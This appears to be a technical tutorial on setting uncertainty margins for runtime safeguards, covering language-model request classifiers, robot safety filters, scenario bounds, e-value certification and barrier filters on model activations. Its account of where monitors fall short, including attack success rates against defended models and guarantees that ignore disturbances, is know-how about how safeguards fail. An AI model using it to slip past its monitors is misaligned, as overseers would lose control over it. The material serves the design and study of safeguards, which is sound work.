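# Choosing uncertainty margins for runtime AI safeguards from finite data

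## What is an uncertainty margin?

A runtime safeguard is a component that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions during deployment and can block them, replace them or escalate them to a person. In most safeguards, a monitor gives each case a danger score, and the safeguard intervenes when the score reaches a set threshold. The score is only an estimate of how dangerous the case is, so a designer who must keep harm within a limit has to allow for error. The uncertainty margin is the gap the designer leaves between the estimate and the limit to allow for that error.

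In practice, the designer has a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples, and the margin has to cover whatever those examples leave unknown. Its size would be easy to choose with unlimited data.

### Two safeguards

One common safeguard is a classifier that scores requests to a language model. Anthropic has built such classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a probe that takes little compute reads the guarded model's internal activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that takes more. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the two outputs, and the system refuses if the score is too high. Leaving aside the two stages, the safeguard compares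 one score per request with one threshold. The score is a proxy for whether the answer would help someone do serious harm, which nobody can observe at that moment.

The other example is a filter that corrects a robot's actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small vehicle that must stay inside a race track and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second. A task controller proposes accelerations. The filter has a monitor that checks whether a proposal preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the vehicle safe, and a rule for overriding the controller. Some filters switch to the fallback only at the edge of the safe region, which interferes least but can make the vehicle jerk back and forth there. Others compute the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

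A vehicle can be inside the track and still be certain to crash. This one can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, so at top speed it needs about 1.1 metres to slow down. If it is heading at that speed for a wall half a metre away and has no time to turn, it will hit the wall. The monitor therefore evaluates a function of the whole state (position, heading, speed and turn rate) that is non-negative exactly when some sequence of controls still avoids failure. Control engineers often use a barrier function for this purpose.

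The tutorial's vehicle follows known equations exactly. Real robots slip and their sensors drift, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists justified uncertainty bounds on the state estimate among a filter's requirements.

Suppose the robot's estimate of its distance from a wall can be wrong by up to 4 centimetres. A filter that steps in when the estimated clearance reaches zero will sometimes act after the robot has hit the wall. Stepping in at an estimated 4 centimetres avoids this, and those 4 centimetres are the margin. The same reasoning lowers the classifier's threshold. A threshold of 0.8 may seem to catch enough harmful requests in a test sample, but the classifier may do better on that sample than it will in use. The designer might therefore intervene at scores of 0.7 and above, which gives a margin of 0.1.

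### What a wrong margin costs

If the margin is too small, the safeguard lets harmful cases through, and the share it lets through is called the miss rate, or false negative rate. A margin that is too large obstructs legitimate work. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases in which the safeguard intervenes. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards for language models, uses the same two measures but calls the share of attacks that get past a safeguard its "pass guardrail rate". For a given monitor, moving the threshold cannot lower both rates at once.

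*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this exchange on email. It had Claude Sonnet 4 score emails for phishing and spam, and chose a threshold on validation data to keep false alarms at or below 1%. On test emails, the false-alarm rate was 4.0%. A higher threshold, calibrated on 2,000 separate legitimate emails, lowered the rate to 0.8%, but the share of malicious emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, so the misses doubled. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a false-alarm rate four times the target, since the validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails. Claude returned only eleven distinct scores, so the threshold could move only in large jumps. With a classifier that produced 1,176 distinct scores, the uncalibrated threshold stayed within the target.

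Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because harmless cases usually far outnumber harmful ones. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. A classifier that catches 90% of the phishing flags 450 such emails, and a false-alarm rate of 1% adds about 500 legitimate ones. The same problem arises with language models. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its viability. Their own system flagged 0.05% in a month-long trial, or 500 requests per million instead of 3,800. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had changed that model's safeguards to reduce false alarms, so that they block about 85% fewer biology requests. Virology, toxicology and other work with both peaceful and harmful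 uses stayed off limits.

Too wide a margin can leave a robot with no permitted action. A robot 50 centimetres wide in a 60-centimetre corridor has 5 centimetres to spare on each side. It can drive through with a margin of 4 centimetres, but a margin of 6 forbids every position in the corridor. A filter that looks for the nearest permitted action then finds none. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for reinforcement learning, points out that the calculation also does not identify the least harmful of the forbidden actions.

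Designers therefore add a fallback, an action or policy that they assume to be safe. The filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) holds the robot still if it cannot find an adequate correction. Stopping immediately is harder for a vehicle at speed. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that the robot first brake with a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, then back up to the last state that had a permitted action, search again for a plan, and finally call a human operator. The paper also recommends that developers report, alongside the collision rate, how often the robot resorts to each step, because a robot that stops constantly may be safe but is of little use.

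### What the data must resemble

To choose a margin from data, the designer needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that were not used in training. The designer computes the margin or the threshold from these cases. The set excludes training cases because the model has already adapted to them, so its error on them tends to be lower than its error on new cases.

The labels also need to be right. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available safety classifier of the same name, reports that the smaller version's miss rate on an English benchmark fell from 9.5% to 3.1% once the developers corrected annotation errors. Most of the apparent misses were requests that the classifier had no reason to block. The developers had an interest in that conclusion, but even a much smaller labelling error would be large compared with a target miss rate of 1%.

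Calibration cases are informative only if they resemble the cases to come. This requirement is usually formalized as exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and deployment cases would not change their joint distribution. In symbols, $(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ has the same distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every permutation $\sigma$ (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. If the scores of $n$ calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable and none of them tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking.

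Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the calibration data and the process that produces the data in deployment. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then encounters snow in Boston. A request classifier faces a shift when its calibration set consists of attacks that paid testers wrote last year and its users have since found new ones. Adding more data from the old process does not help, because it only describes that process more accurately.

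### Risk level and confidence

A guarantee such as "this safeguard misses at most 1% of harmful requests" involves two probabilities. The risk level, α, is the failure rate that the designer will tolerate on the cases the safeguard will meet, here 1%. The confidence parameter, δ, is the tolerated probability that the guarantee is false because the calibration sample, the data used to choose the threshold, was unlucky. A designer who also sets δ to 1% accepts a 1% chance that the true miss rate is higher than promised.

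A marginal guarantee uses only α. It bounds the probability that a new harmful request slips through, on average over new requests and also over the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn, as *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) spells out. A high-confidence guarantee uses both numbers and applies to the threshold actually chosen:

$$\Pr(\text{miss rate of the chosen threshold} \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

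where the probability is over calibration sets. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, gave this definition for general losses, building on statistical work on tolerance regions from the 1940s.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. A designer tolerates a miss rate of 10% and sets the threshold at the lowest score among ten harmful requests. An eleventh harmful request is equally likely to take any of eleven places in the ranking, so it scores below the other ten, and is missed, with probability 1/11, or about 9%, and the marginal guarantee holds. But the miss rate of this particular threshold exceeds 15% whenever all ten calibration requests come from the top 85% of the score distribution, which for independent draws has probability $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. To have 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10% with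 the same rule, the designer would need at least 29 harmful requests, the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n \le 0.05$.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found almost the same figure in real data. They calibrated a classifier of colon tissue to produce short lists of possible labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. When each calibration set had ten images, 19% of the sets led to a success rate below 85%, even though the average over all sets met the target. With 200 images per set, this shortfall disappeared. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the result on every patient gets the success rate from that one calibration set, which may be below the average, and so does a company that calibrates a monitor once and deploys it.

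A high-confidence guarantee requires a stronger assumption as well as more data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove theirs for independent draws from one distribution, and note that exchangeability alone is too weak to support it. The guarantee also doesn't protect every subgroup, because the miss rate is an average over requests. A monitor could miss 0.5% of harmful requests in English and 10% of those in a language that makes up a twentieth of the total, and still meet a 1% target overall. Calibrating each group separately would fix this, but leaves less data for each. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in aircraft design, where engineers want error bounds for each region of an aircraft but have few data points for some of them.

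### Five hundred harmful requests

In a more realistic example, a developer has finished training a monitor and will not change it again. The developer has a calibration set of 500 labelled harmful requests and wants a miss rate of at most 1% in deployment, so α is 1%. Where a high-confidence guarantee is needed, δ is 5%.

The obvious threshold lets exactly five of the 500 harmful requests through, a measured miss rate of 1%, and includes no margin. If the 500 are independent draws from the population the monitor will screen, and no two scores tie, a binomial calculation gives a 62% chance that this threshold's true miss rate is above 1%. The threshold therefore has to be lowered, by an amount that depends on which guarantee the developer wants and which assumptions the developer will accept. The 500 harmful requests can't be used to estimate how many false alarms this will add.

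Three families of methods turn data into margins, and they differ mainly in their assumptions. Robust control assumes that the real system never departs from its model by more than a known amount. Gaussian process methods assume a smooth function, so measurements at some points limit its values nearby. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeable data but nothing about the monitor's accuracy.

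## How does robust control set a margin from data?

Robust control is the branch of control engineering for systems that engineers can model only approximately. The margin covers the difference between what the model predicts and what the system does. Engineers can derive a limit on that difference from physical knowledge, estimate one from measurements, or combine the two.

### The barrier condition

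Take a robot near a wall. Let $x_t$ be its state at step $t$, $u_t$ the control it applies, and $h$ a barrier function, so that $h(x) \ge 0$ exactly when the state $x$ is safe. A barrier filter tries to ensure that

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, the robot may use at most a quarter of its remaining clearance in one step. If it starts in a safe state, $h(x_t) \ge (1-\gamma)^t h(x_0) \ge 0$ at every later step, so it stays safe. Setting $\gamma = 1$ only requires the next state to be safe, and smaller values make the robot slow down earlier.

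The filter must choose $u_t$ before anyone can observe $x_{t+1}$. All it has is a model $\hat f$, which predicts the next state as $\hat f(x_t, u_t)$. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use a standard remedy, which is to subtract a margin $c$ from the predicted value:

$$h(\hat f(x_t,u_t)) - c \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t).$$

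Among the controls that satisfy this tightened condition, the filter applies the one closest to the task controller's proposal. After the robot has moved, it can measure how far the true value fell short of the prediction. This shortfall is the barrier loss,

$$Y_t = \max\{h(\hat f(x_t,u_t)) - h(x_{t+1}),\, 0\}.$$

Combining the definition of the loss with the tightened condition gives

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge h(\hat f(x_t,u_t)) - Y_t \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t) + (c - Y_t).$$

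If $Y_t \le c$, the last bracket is not negative, and the real system satisfies the original barrier condition. Therefore, if a robot starts safe and its loss never exceeds $c$, it stays safe indefinitely.

Only errors that reduce $h$ count towards the loss, so a single number can serve as the margin even when the state has many dimensions. For example, if the wheels slip parallel to the wall, the loss is zero.

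The margin $c$ can keep the robot further from the wall than $c$ itself. Suppose $h$ is the distance to the wall, $\gamma = 0.25$ and $c = 4$ centimetres. A robot 10 centimetres away needs a predicted distance of at least $7.5 + 4 = 11.5$ centimetres, so it has to back off. It has to do so whenever it is closer than $c/\gamma = 16$ centimetres. With $\gamma = 1$, that threshold equals the margin, 4 centimetres.

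### The worst case

The classical choice of $c$ is an upper bound on the loss over every state, control and disturbance the robot could meet. The engineer derives this bound from physical knowledge. If slipping can displace the robot by at most 1 centimetre per step, its distance to the wall can't fall short of the prediction by more than 1 centimetre, so $c = 1$ centimetre is enough. More generally, if $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state, and the predicted state is never off by more than $\epsilon$, then $c = L\epsilon$ is enough. The guarantee needs no risk level or confidence parameter, because it holds with certainty as long as the bound does.

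To get this certainty, the robot must keep the worst-case margin at every step, including the many on which the error is small. Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a maze under random displacements of up to 1 centimetre per step. The robot took 54.4 seconds on average with the worst-case margin. With no margin, it took 48.7 seconds but violated the barrier condition on 24.9% of steps. In a tighter space, the worst-case margin could leave the robot with no permitted control. Engineers often build the bound from several extremes, such as the highest speed and the most slippery floor, which makes the margin even larger.

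Data alone can't establish the worst-case error, because the largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on it. Doubling the largest observed error may well give a safe margin, but doesn't guarantee one. A guarantee based on data must allow a small probability that an error exceeds the margin. Some methods provide such a guarantee by using a Gaussian process to model the error as a smooth function of the state, while others work directly with the sampled errors.

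### Sampling the errors

Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed much of the theory of the scenario approach, which requires a constraint to hold for every error in the sample rather than for every possible error. When there is only one margin to choose, this means setting $c$ to the largest of the $n$ recorded losses.

How good is that margin? Suppose the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let $q$ be the value that a new loss exceeds with probability exactly α. The margin fails to meet the risk level α only if it is smaller than $q$, which happens only if all $n$ recorded losses fell below $q$. Each of them does so with probability $1-\alpha$. The probability of an unlucky sample is therefore $(1-\alpha)^n$, and the margin carries a high-confidence guarantee if

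$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For α = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the engineer needs 299 samples. At 95% confidence, $n \approx 3/\alpha$.

The same calculation gave the 29 harmful requests needed to show that a monitor's miss rate is at most 10%. With the threshold again at the lowest score, 299 independent requests give 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, and 500 give 95% confidence that it is at most 0.6%. Testers also use the formula when they run a finished system $n$ times without a failure. If the system's failure rate were above $\alpha$, the probability of seeing no failures would be below $(1-\alpha)^n$.

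Some margins have more than one parameter. The robot's error may grow with its speed $v$, and the engineer might then use a margin of $a + bv$, choosing the numbers $a$ and $b$ to make the average margin as small as possible while covering every recorded loss. This is a convex optimisation problem with two variables. In a convex problem with $d$ variables, at most $d$ samples determine the solution, in the sense that removing any one of them would change it. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) calls them support constraints. With one parameter, the only such sample is the largest loss. The general result of Campi and Garatti is

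$$\Pr(\text{violation probability} > \alpha) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i},$$

where the violation probability is the chance that a new error breaks the chosen constraint. To obtain a high-confidence guarantee, the engineer picks the smallest $n$ for which the sum is at most δ. For $d = 1$ the sum reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$. At the same α and δ, two parameters need 473 samples and ten need about 1,570, so extra flexibility costs data, though less than in proportion. The theorem requires independent samples, a convex problem and a unique solution.

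If the margin equals the largest loss, one outlier, such as a faulty sensor reading, can make it useless. The engineer can decide in advance to discard the $k$ largest losses, and for a single parameter the formula then holds with $k+1$ in place of $d$. Discarding one loss therefore requires 473 samples, and discarding two requires 628. With more parameters, the older bounds for discarding are loose. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) gives a tighter bound for a procedure that solves a series of problems and removes at least the samples that determine each solution. A filter may also have several requirements, such as a minimum clearance and a maximum speed. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) gives tighter joint guarantees for these cases by excluding combinations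 of high individual risks that separate calculations would allow.

For a robot, independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A wet patch of floor produces large errors on several consecutive steps, so 299 steps from one run contain less information than 299 separate draws. The risk level also applies to each step. At ten steps per second, α = 1% allows the error to exceed the margin once every ten seconds on average. Treating a whole run as one sample solves both problems. If the engineer records the largest loss in each of 299 independent runs and uses the maximum as the margin, then with 95% confidence, at most 1% of future runs will exceed it at any step. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes a similar choice in predictive control, where each scenario is a disturbance sequence covering the whole planning horizon. Collecting 299 runs takes more work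 than collecting 299 steps, and with the new margin the robot may enter states that the recorded runs never visited.

### A ball around the data

The scenario approach assumes that new errors come from the same distribution as the sample. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation protects against a whole set of distributions around the sample. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one must move probability to turn the first into the second. The engineer starts from the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which gives each recorded error probability $1/n$, and considers every distribution within a radius $r$ of it. The margin is the smallest $c$ that satisfies

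$$\sup_{Q:\; W(Q, \hat P_n) \le r} Q(Y > c) \le \alpha.$$

If this ball contains the true distribution, the margin meets the risk level. The rigorous way to choose $r$ is therefore to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples.

When the risk level $\alpha$ is small, even a radius $r$ much smaller than a typical error can account for most of the margin. Moving 1% of the probability by 1 centimetre is an average movement of only 0.1 millimetres, so a ball with a radius of 0.1 millimetres includes distributions in which the largest 1% of errors are all a centimetre larger than recorded. When the required margin is larger than every recorded error, it equals the average of the largest share $\alpha$ of those errors plus $r/\alpha$.

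Rigorous radii aren't tiny either. They come from theorems on how quickly an empirical distribution approaches the true one, which is slow in many dimensions. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), with the average distance used here, halving the radius for $m$-dimensional data takes $2^m$ times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many for ten-dimensional disturbances. A single barrier loss is one-dimensional, so it avoids this problem, but *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) notes that the standard formula also contains unknown constants and makes no use of the observed sample. Even when the constants can be computed, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) finds that the ball is larger than necessary, because it misses the true distribution far less often than δ allows. Although that paper introduced several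 of the main guarantees, it recommends choosing the radius in practice by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which test candidate values on resampled or held-out data.

The ball only needs to be large enough that its worst case is at least as bad as the truth for the decision at hand. This can often be achieved with a much smaller radius than the ball would need to contain the true distribution. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) used this idea to derive a radius that avoids the curse of dimensionality. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that the high-probability guarantee for the true distribution no longer follows when the radius is chosen by heuristics.

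For a single number such as $c$, the scenario rule looks better when the samples are independent, because it has no unknown constants. The ball is more useful when the engineer expects deployment to differ from the sample and can say by how much. In that case, $r$ is partly an assumption about the future, which the engineer can't confirm from the sample.

### Certifying a margin while the robot runs

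The methods so far use a sample collected before deployment. Trakas and colleagues instead let the robot start with a cautious margin and reduce it as evidence accumulates. The robot checks the evidence at every step, but an ordinary statistical test is valid for only one look at the data. Someone who keeps looking until the result is favourable will eventually be misled. The robot therefore needs an anytime-valid test, whose error bound holds however often it checks.

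Trakas and colleagues build one from e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here, the hypothesis is that a candidate margin $c$ is inadequate, meaning that the loss exceeds it with probability at least α at every step, given everything that has happened so far. The evidence starts at $E_0 = 1$. After each step, the robot sets $Z_t = 1$ if the loss exceeded the candidate and $Z_t = 0$ otherwise, and updates

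$$E_{t+1} = E_t\,[1 + \lambda(\alpha - Z_t)],$$

where λ controls how strongly each observation counts. If the true exceedance probability is $p \ge \alpha$, the expected factor is $1 + \lambda(\alpha - p) \le 1$. For an inadequate margin, then, the evidence doesn't grow on average.

The update works like a bet. A gambler starts with one pound and plays games that are fair or unfavourable. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 pounds, the expected fortune at that point can be no more than the initial pound, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. Ville's inequality states this for evidence processes in general:

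$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{t \ge 0} E_t \ge \frac{1}{\delta}\Big) \le \delta \quad \text{if the hypothesis is true}.$$

The supremum covers all times, so the robot can check after every step and certify the candidate as soon as the evidence reaches $1/\delta$.

In the paper's example, α = 10%, δ = 5% and λ = 0.5. Each step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. The evidence must reach 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances, since $1.05^{61} \approx 19.6$ and $1.05^{62} \approx 20.6$. Each exceedance cancels the gain from about twelve steps without one.

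The scenario rule would need only 29 clean samples for the same α and δ, and the difference is due to λ. At the largest permitted value, $\lambda = 1/(1-\alpha)$, each clean step multiplies the evidence by $1/(1-\alpha)$, so after $n$ clean steps the evidence has reached $1/\delta$ exactly when $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. But a single exceedance multiplies the evidence by zero, and it stays at zero from then on. With a smaller λ, the evidence takes longer to reach $1/\delta$ but can still get there after some exceedances. Trakas and colleagues average the evidence over five values of λ, so they don't have to guess which is best.

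The procedure tests seven candidate margins at once, from 30% to 90% of the initial margin. Testing seven hypotheses would normally multiply the error probability by seven. Here it stays at δ because any loss that exceeds a larger margin also exceeds every smaller one, so the evidence for a larger margin is always at least as strong as the evidence for a smaller one.

A certificate shows only that the exceedance risk was below α at some point during the test. The risk may have risen since. In a simulation of daily stock losses, the method certified a margin of 2.3% on day 725, and the true risk of exceeding it later rose above the 5% limit. To use a certificate in control, Trakas and colleagues therefore need two assumptions:

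- The engineer knows an initial margin $c_{\max}$ that leaves a permitted control in every state and that the loss never exceeds.
- The engineer knows a bound on how much the exceedance risk can have risen since the test. The bound grows with the change in the robot's state and control, and with any drift in the disturbances.

The second assumption lets the designer reserve a buffer for increases in the exceedance risk. If the designer will tolerate a risk of $\alpha_0 = 30\%$ and the test certifies that it is at most 25%, the filter may use the margin only while the bound on the increase is at most 5 percentage points. Otherwise it uses another certified margin or returns to $c_{\max}$. New tests start at regular intervals, and the total error probability δ is divided among them. Under the two assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the exceedance risk stays within $\alpha_0$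 at every step of the run.

The maze measured 9 by 9 metres and contained 6 interior walls and 13 cones. The table gives averages over 200 simulated runs per method. The certified margins use $\alpha_0 = 30\%$, $\alpha = 25\%$ and $\delta = 20\%$. Quantile tracking, an existing method, adjusts the margin after each step to keep the long-run average rate of exceedances at 30%.

| Margin | Average size, relative to $c_{\max}$ | Time to goal | Steps violating the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30% |
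|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.00 | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, tight bound on risk increase | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Certified, loose bound on risk increase | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |

With the tight bound, the robot was as fast as with quantile tracking and kept the risk within the limit throughout. Trakas and colleagues computed that bound from the geometry of nearby obstacles and the distribution of the disturbance's direction. With cruder bounds, the method rarely released a smaller margin and saved no time. In a second environment, a corridor with eight cones, the tight bound halved the margin and cut the average time from 35.9 to 33.9 seconds. No robot with a certified margin touched an obstacle in either environment.

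The formal guarantee is much weaker than this record. With an exceedance risk of 30% per step, the paper's formula for the probability of leaving the safe set at any time reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds. The robots stayed safe because an exceedance usually used up only slightly more of their clearance than planned. A stricter risk level would take too long to certify. At α = 1% and δ = 5%, certification requires 299 steps even with a perfect record, but the robot crossed the maze in about 260.

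Both assumptions also held by construction, since the simulation capped the disturbance at $c_{\max}$ and gave the controller the correct limit on how fast the disturbance distribution could change. Trakas and colleagues tested what happens when the bound on the risk increase is wrong. Halving the bound did no visible harm. When they set it to zero and let the disturbances drift ten times faster than in the main experiments, the risk exceeded its limit in 20% of corridor runs and 12% of maze runs. With the correct bound at that speed of drift, the filter almost always used the worst-case margin. The method can recover performance lost to a worst-case margin, but only if the engineer already has a valid worst-case margin and knows how quickly conditions can change.

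### Filters for language models

To apply this to a language model, a designer has to decide what the state is, how it evolves and what can disturb it. The easiest case is a language model that commands a machine. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters that adjust or override such commands before they reach the motors. The language model replaces the task controller, but the state and its dynamics are still physical.

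Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, extended the idea to agents that perceive the world through text. The state is an encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions, and the dynamics are how the world responds, such as a car moving or a shopping cart filling up. They define failure by outcomes, so in the shopping task the distance to failure is the budget minus the cart total. Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns from simulated runs how close the agent will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. ReGuard is a reachability filter, which means it intervenes when it predicts that failure will soon be unavoidable. It then follows a fallback policy learned at the same time.

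In simulated driving, ReGuard's learned fallback policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that received the true positions and 39.5% for GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning. In the shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept 7 of 8 carts under budget. ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the driving actions from which the fallback could not recover. A margin should correct this kind of optimism, but the driving filter intervened at a predicted value of zero, with no allowance for error. The calculation also omits the disturbance. One text description can fit several real situations, and Pandya and colleagues note that a robust version would have to be safe in all of them. For simplicity, they treat the description as identifying one.

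*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the model's internal activation at one layer, which changes with every token the model generates. The barrier function is a neural network trained to separate activations from safe and unsafe answers. For the dynamics, the method takes the difference between the last two activations as the proposed movement and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition. The formula includes a margin, which Tran and colleagues set to zero "for simplicity", but no disturbance term.

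The filter still blocked many attacks. On Ministral-8B, nine standard attack methods succeeded 51.2% of the time without it and 0.8% with it. Against an attack optimised for the defended model, the success rate fell from 74% to 19.6%, but on Gemma-2-9B it fell only from 70% to 53%. On Qwen2-1.5B, increasing the steering strength a hundredfold cut the optimised attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77%. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing what is actually unsafe, and that it applies to activations rather than text.

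*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest analogue of a robust-control margin. The state consists of the vectors that represent the tokens, and depth in the network replaces time. The filter alters the first token's vector to keep a toxicity score, computed from the last token, a fixed distance below its limit. The disturbance is a bounded error in that alteration, and the filter tightens its constraint by the largest effect such an error could have, as $c$ does for the robot. The paper also accounts for the filter's need to use a smooth substitute for a real toxicity classifier. If the two scores never differ by more than η, the real score keeps the margin minus η. Both bounds are worst-case assumptions, and the paper doesn't estimate either from data.

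The experiment used a toy transformer with two tokens. In 150 runs without disturbances, the score never crossed the toxicity limit, but 1.3% of runs entered the margin, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues consider it plausible that this happened because the theorem describes continuous time, while the simulation moves in steps. They also say their guarantees apply to the mathematical model, not to deployed language models.

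In principle, a developer could set these margins with the methods used for robots, by recording how far the barrier value falls short of its prediction at each token and then applying the scenario rule or an e-value test. This would cover errors in predicting the score. A robot has few other errors to cover, because it can measure its distance to the wall after every step. A language model's filter can only compute its own score again, so if it scores a harmful answer as safe, the recorded data show no shortfall. Bounding that error requires labelled examples of harm.

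## When can a Gaussian process bound be trusted?

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements and gives an error for each estimate. It can work with few measurements because it assumes the function is smooth. Engineers use it mostly for robots and other machines. The error is small near the measurements and large far from them, so a robot can keep a narrow margin on floor it has tested and a wide one elsewhere, whereas the simplest scenario margin is the same everywhere.

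### Estimate and error

Let $f(x)$ be the smallest clearance a robot keeps when its controller has the setting $x$, and call a setting safe if $f(x) \ge 0$. An engineer has tried $n$ settings and recorded a noisy value $y_i$ for each. To predict the rest, the engineer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which specifies how closely the values of $f$ at two settings should resemble each other. A common choice is

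$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale. The kernel equals 1 for identical settings and falls to 0.14 for settings two length scales apart.

Before seeing data, the method treats the values of $f$ as jointly normal, with mean zero and covariance $k$. Conditioning on the measurements gives a posterior mean $\mu$, which is the estimate, and a posterior standard deviation $\sigma$:

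$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the measured settings, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each measured setting, $\mathbf{y}$ contains the measurements, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance the engineer assumes. After a single noise-free measurement of 1, the estimate half a length scale away is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47. Two length scales away, the estimate is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.99, almost the same as with no data.

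The formula for $\sigma$ depends on the kernel and on where the engineer measured, but not on the measured values $\mathbf{y}$, so $\sigma$ is no larger when $f$ varies much faster than the kernel assumes.

### Two readings of the bound

A safety guarantee needs a multiplier β for which

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x).$$

The engineer can then accept a setting if $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) \ge 0$, and $\beta\sigma(x)$ is the margin.

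Under the Bayesian interpretation, $f$ is a random draw from the prior distribution. If the noise model is also correct, then given the data, $f(x)$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. With $\beta = 1.96$, the interval $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$ therefore contains $f(x)$ with 95% probability at any one setting $x$. Covering all settings at once requires a larger $\beta$. This probability is an average over all the functions the prior could have produced, so it doesn't guarantee the same coverage for the particular $f$ of the engineer's robot.

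On the frequentist reading, $f$ is fixed and only the noise is random. Something must then limit how wild $f$ can be. The usual assumption is that $f$ belongs to the kernel's function space, known as its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and has a norm of at most $B$ there. The space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i a_i k(\cdot, z_i)$, and limits of such sums. The norm of a finite sum is

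$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(z_i,z_j)}.$$

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Tall functions and functions that vary quickly have larger norms.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out a value of β that an engineer can compute under this assumption. For a regression with λ = 1, it is

$$\beta = B + s\sqrt{\log\det(I + K) + 2\log(1/\delta)}.$$

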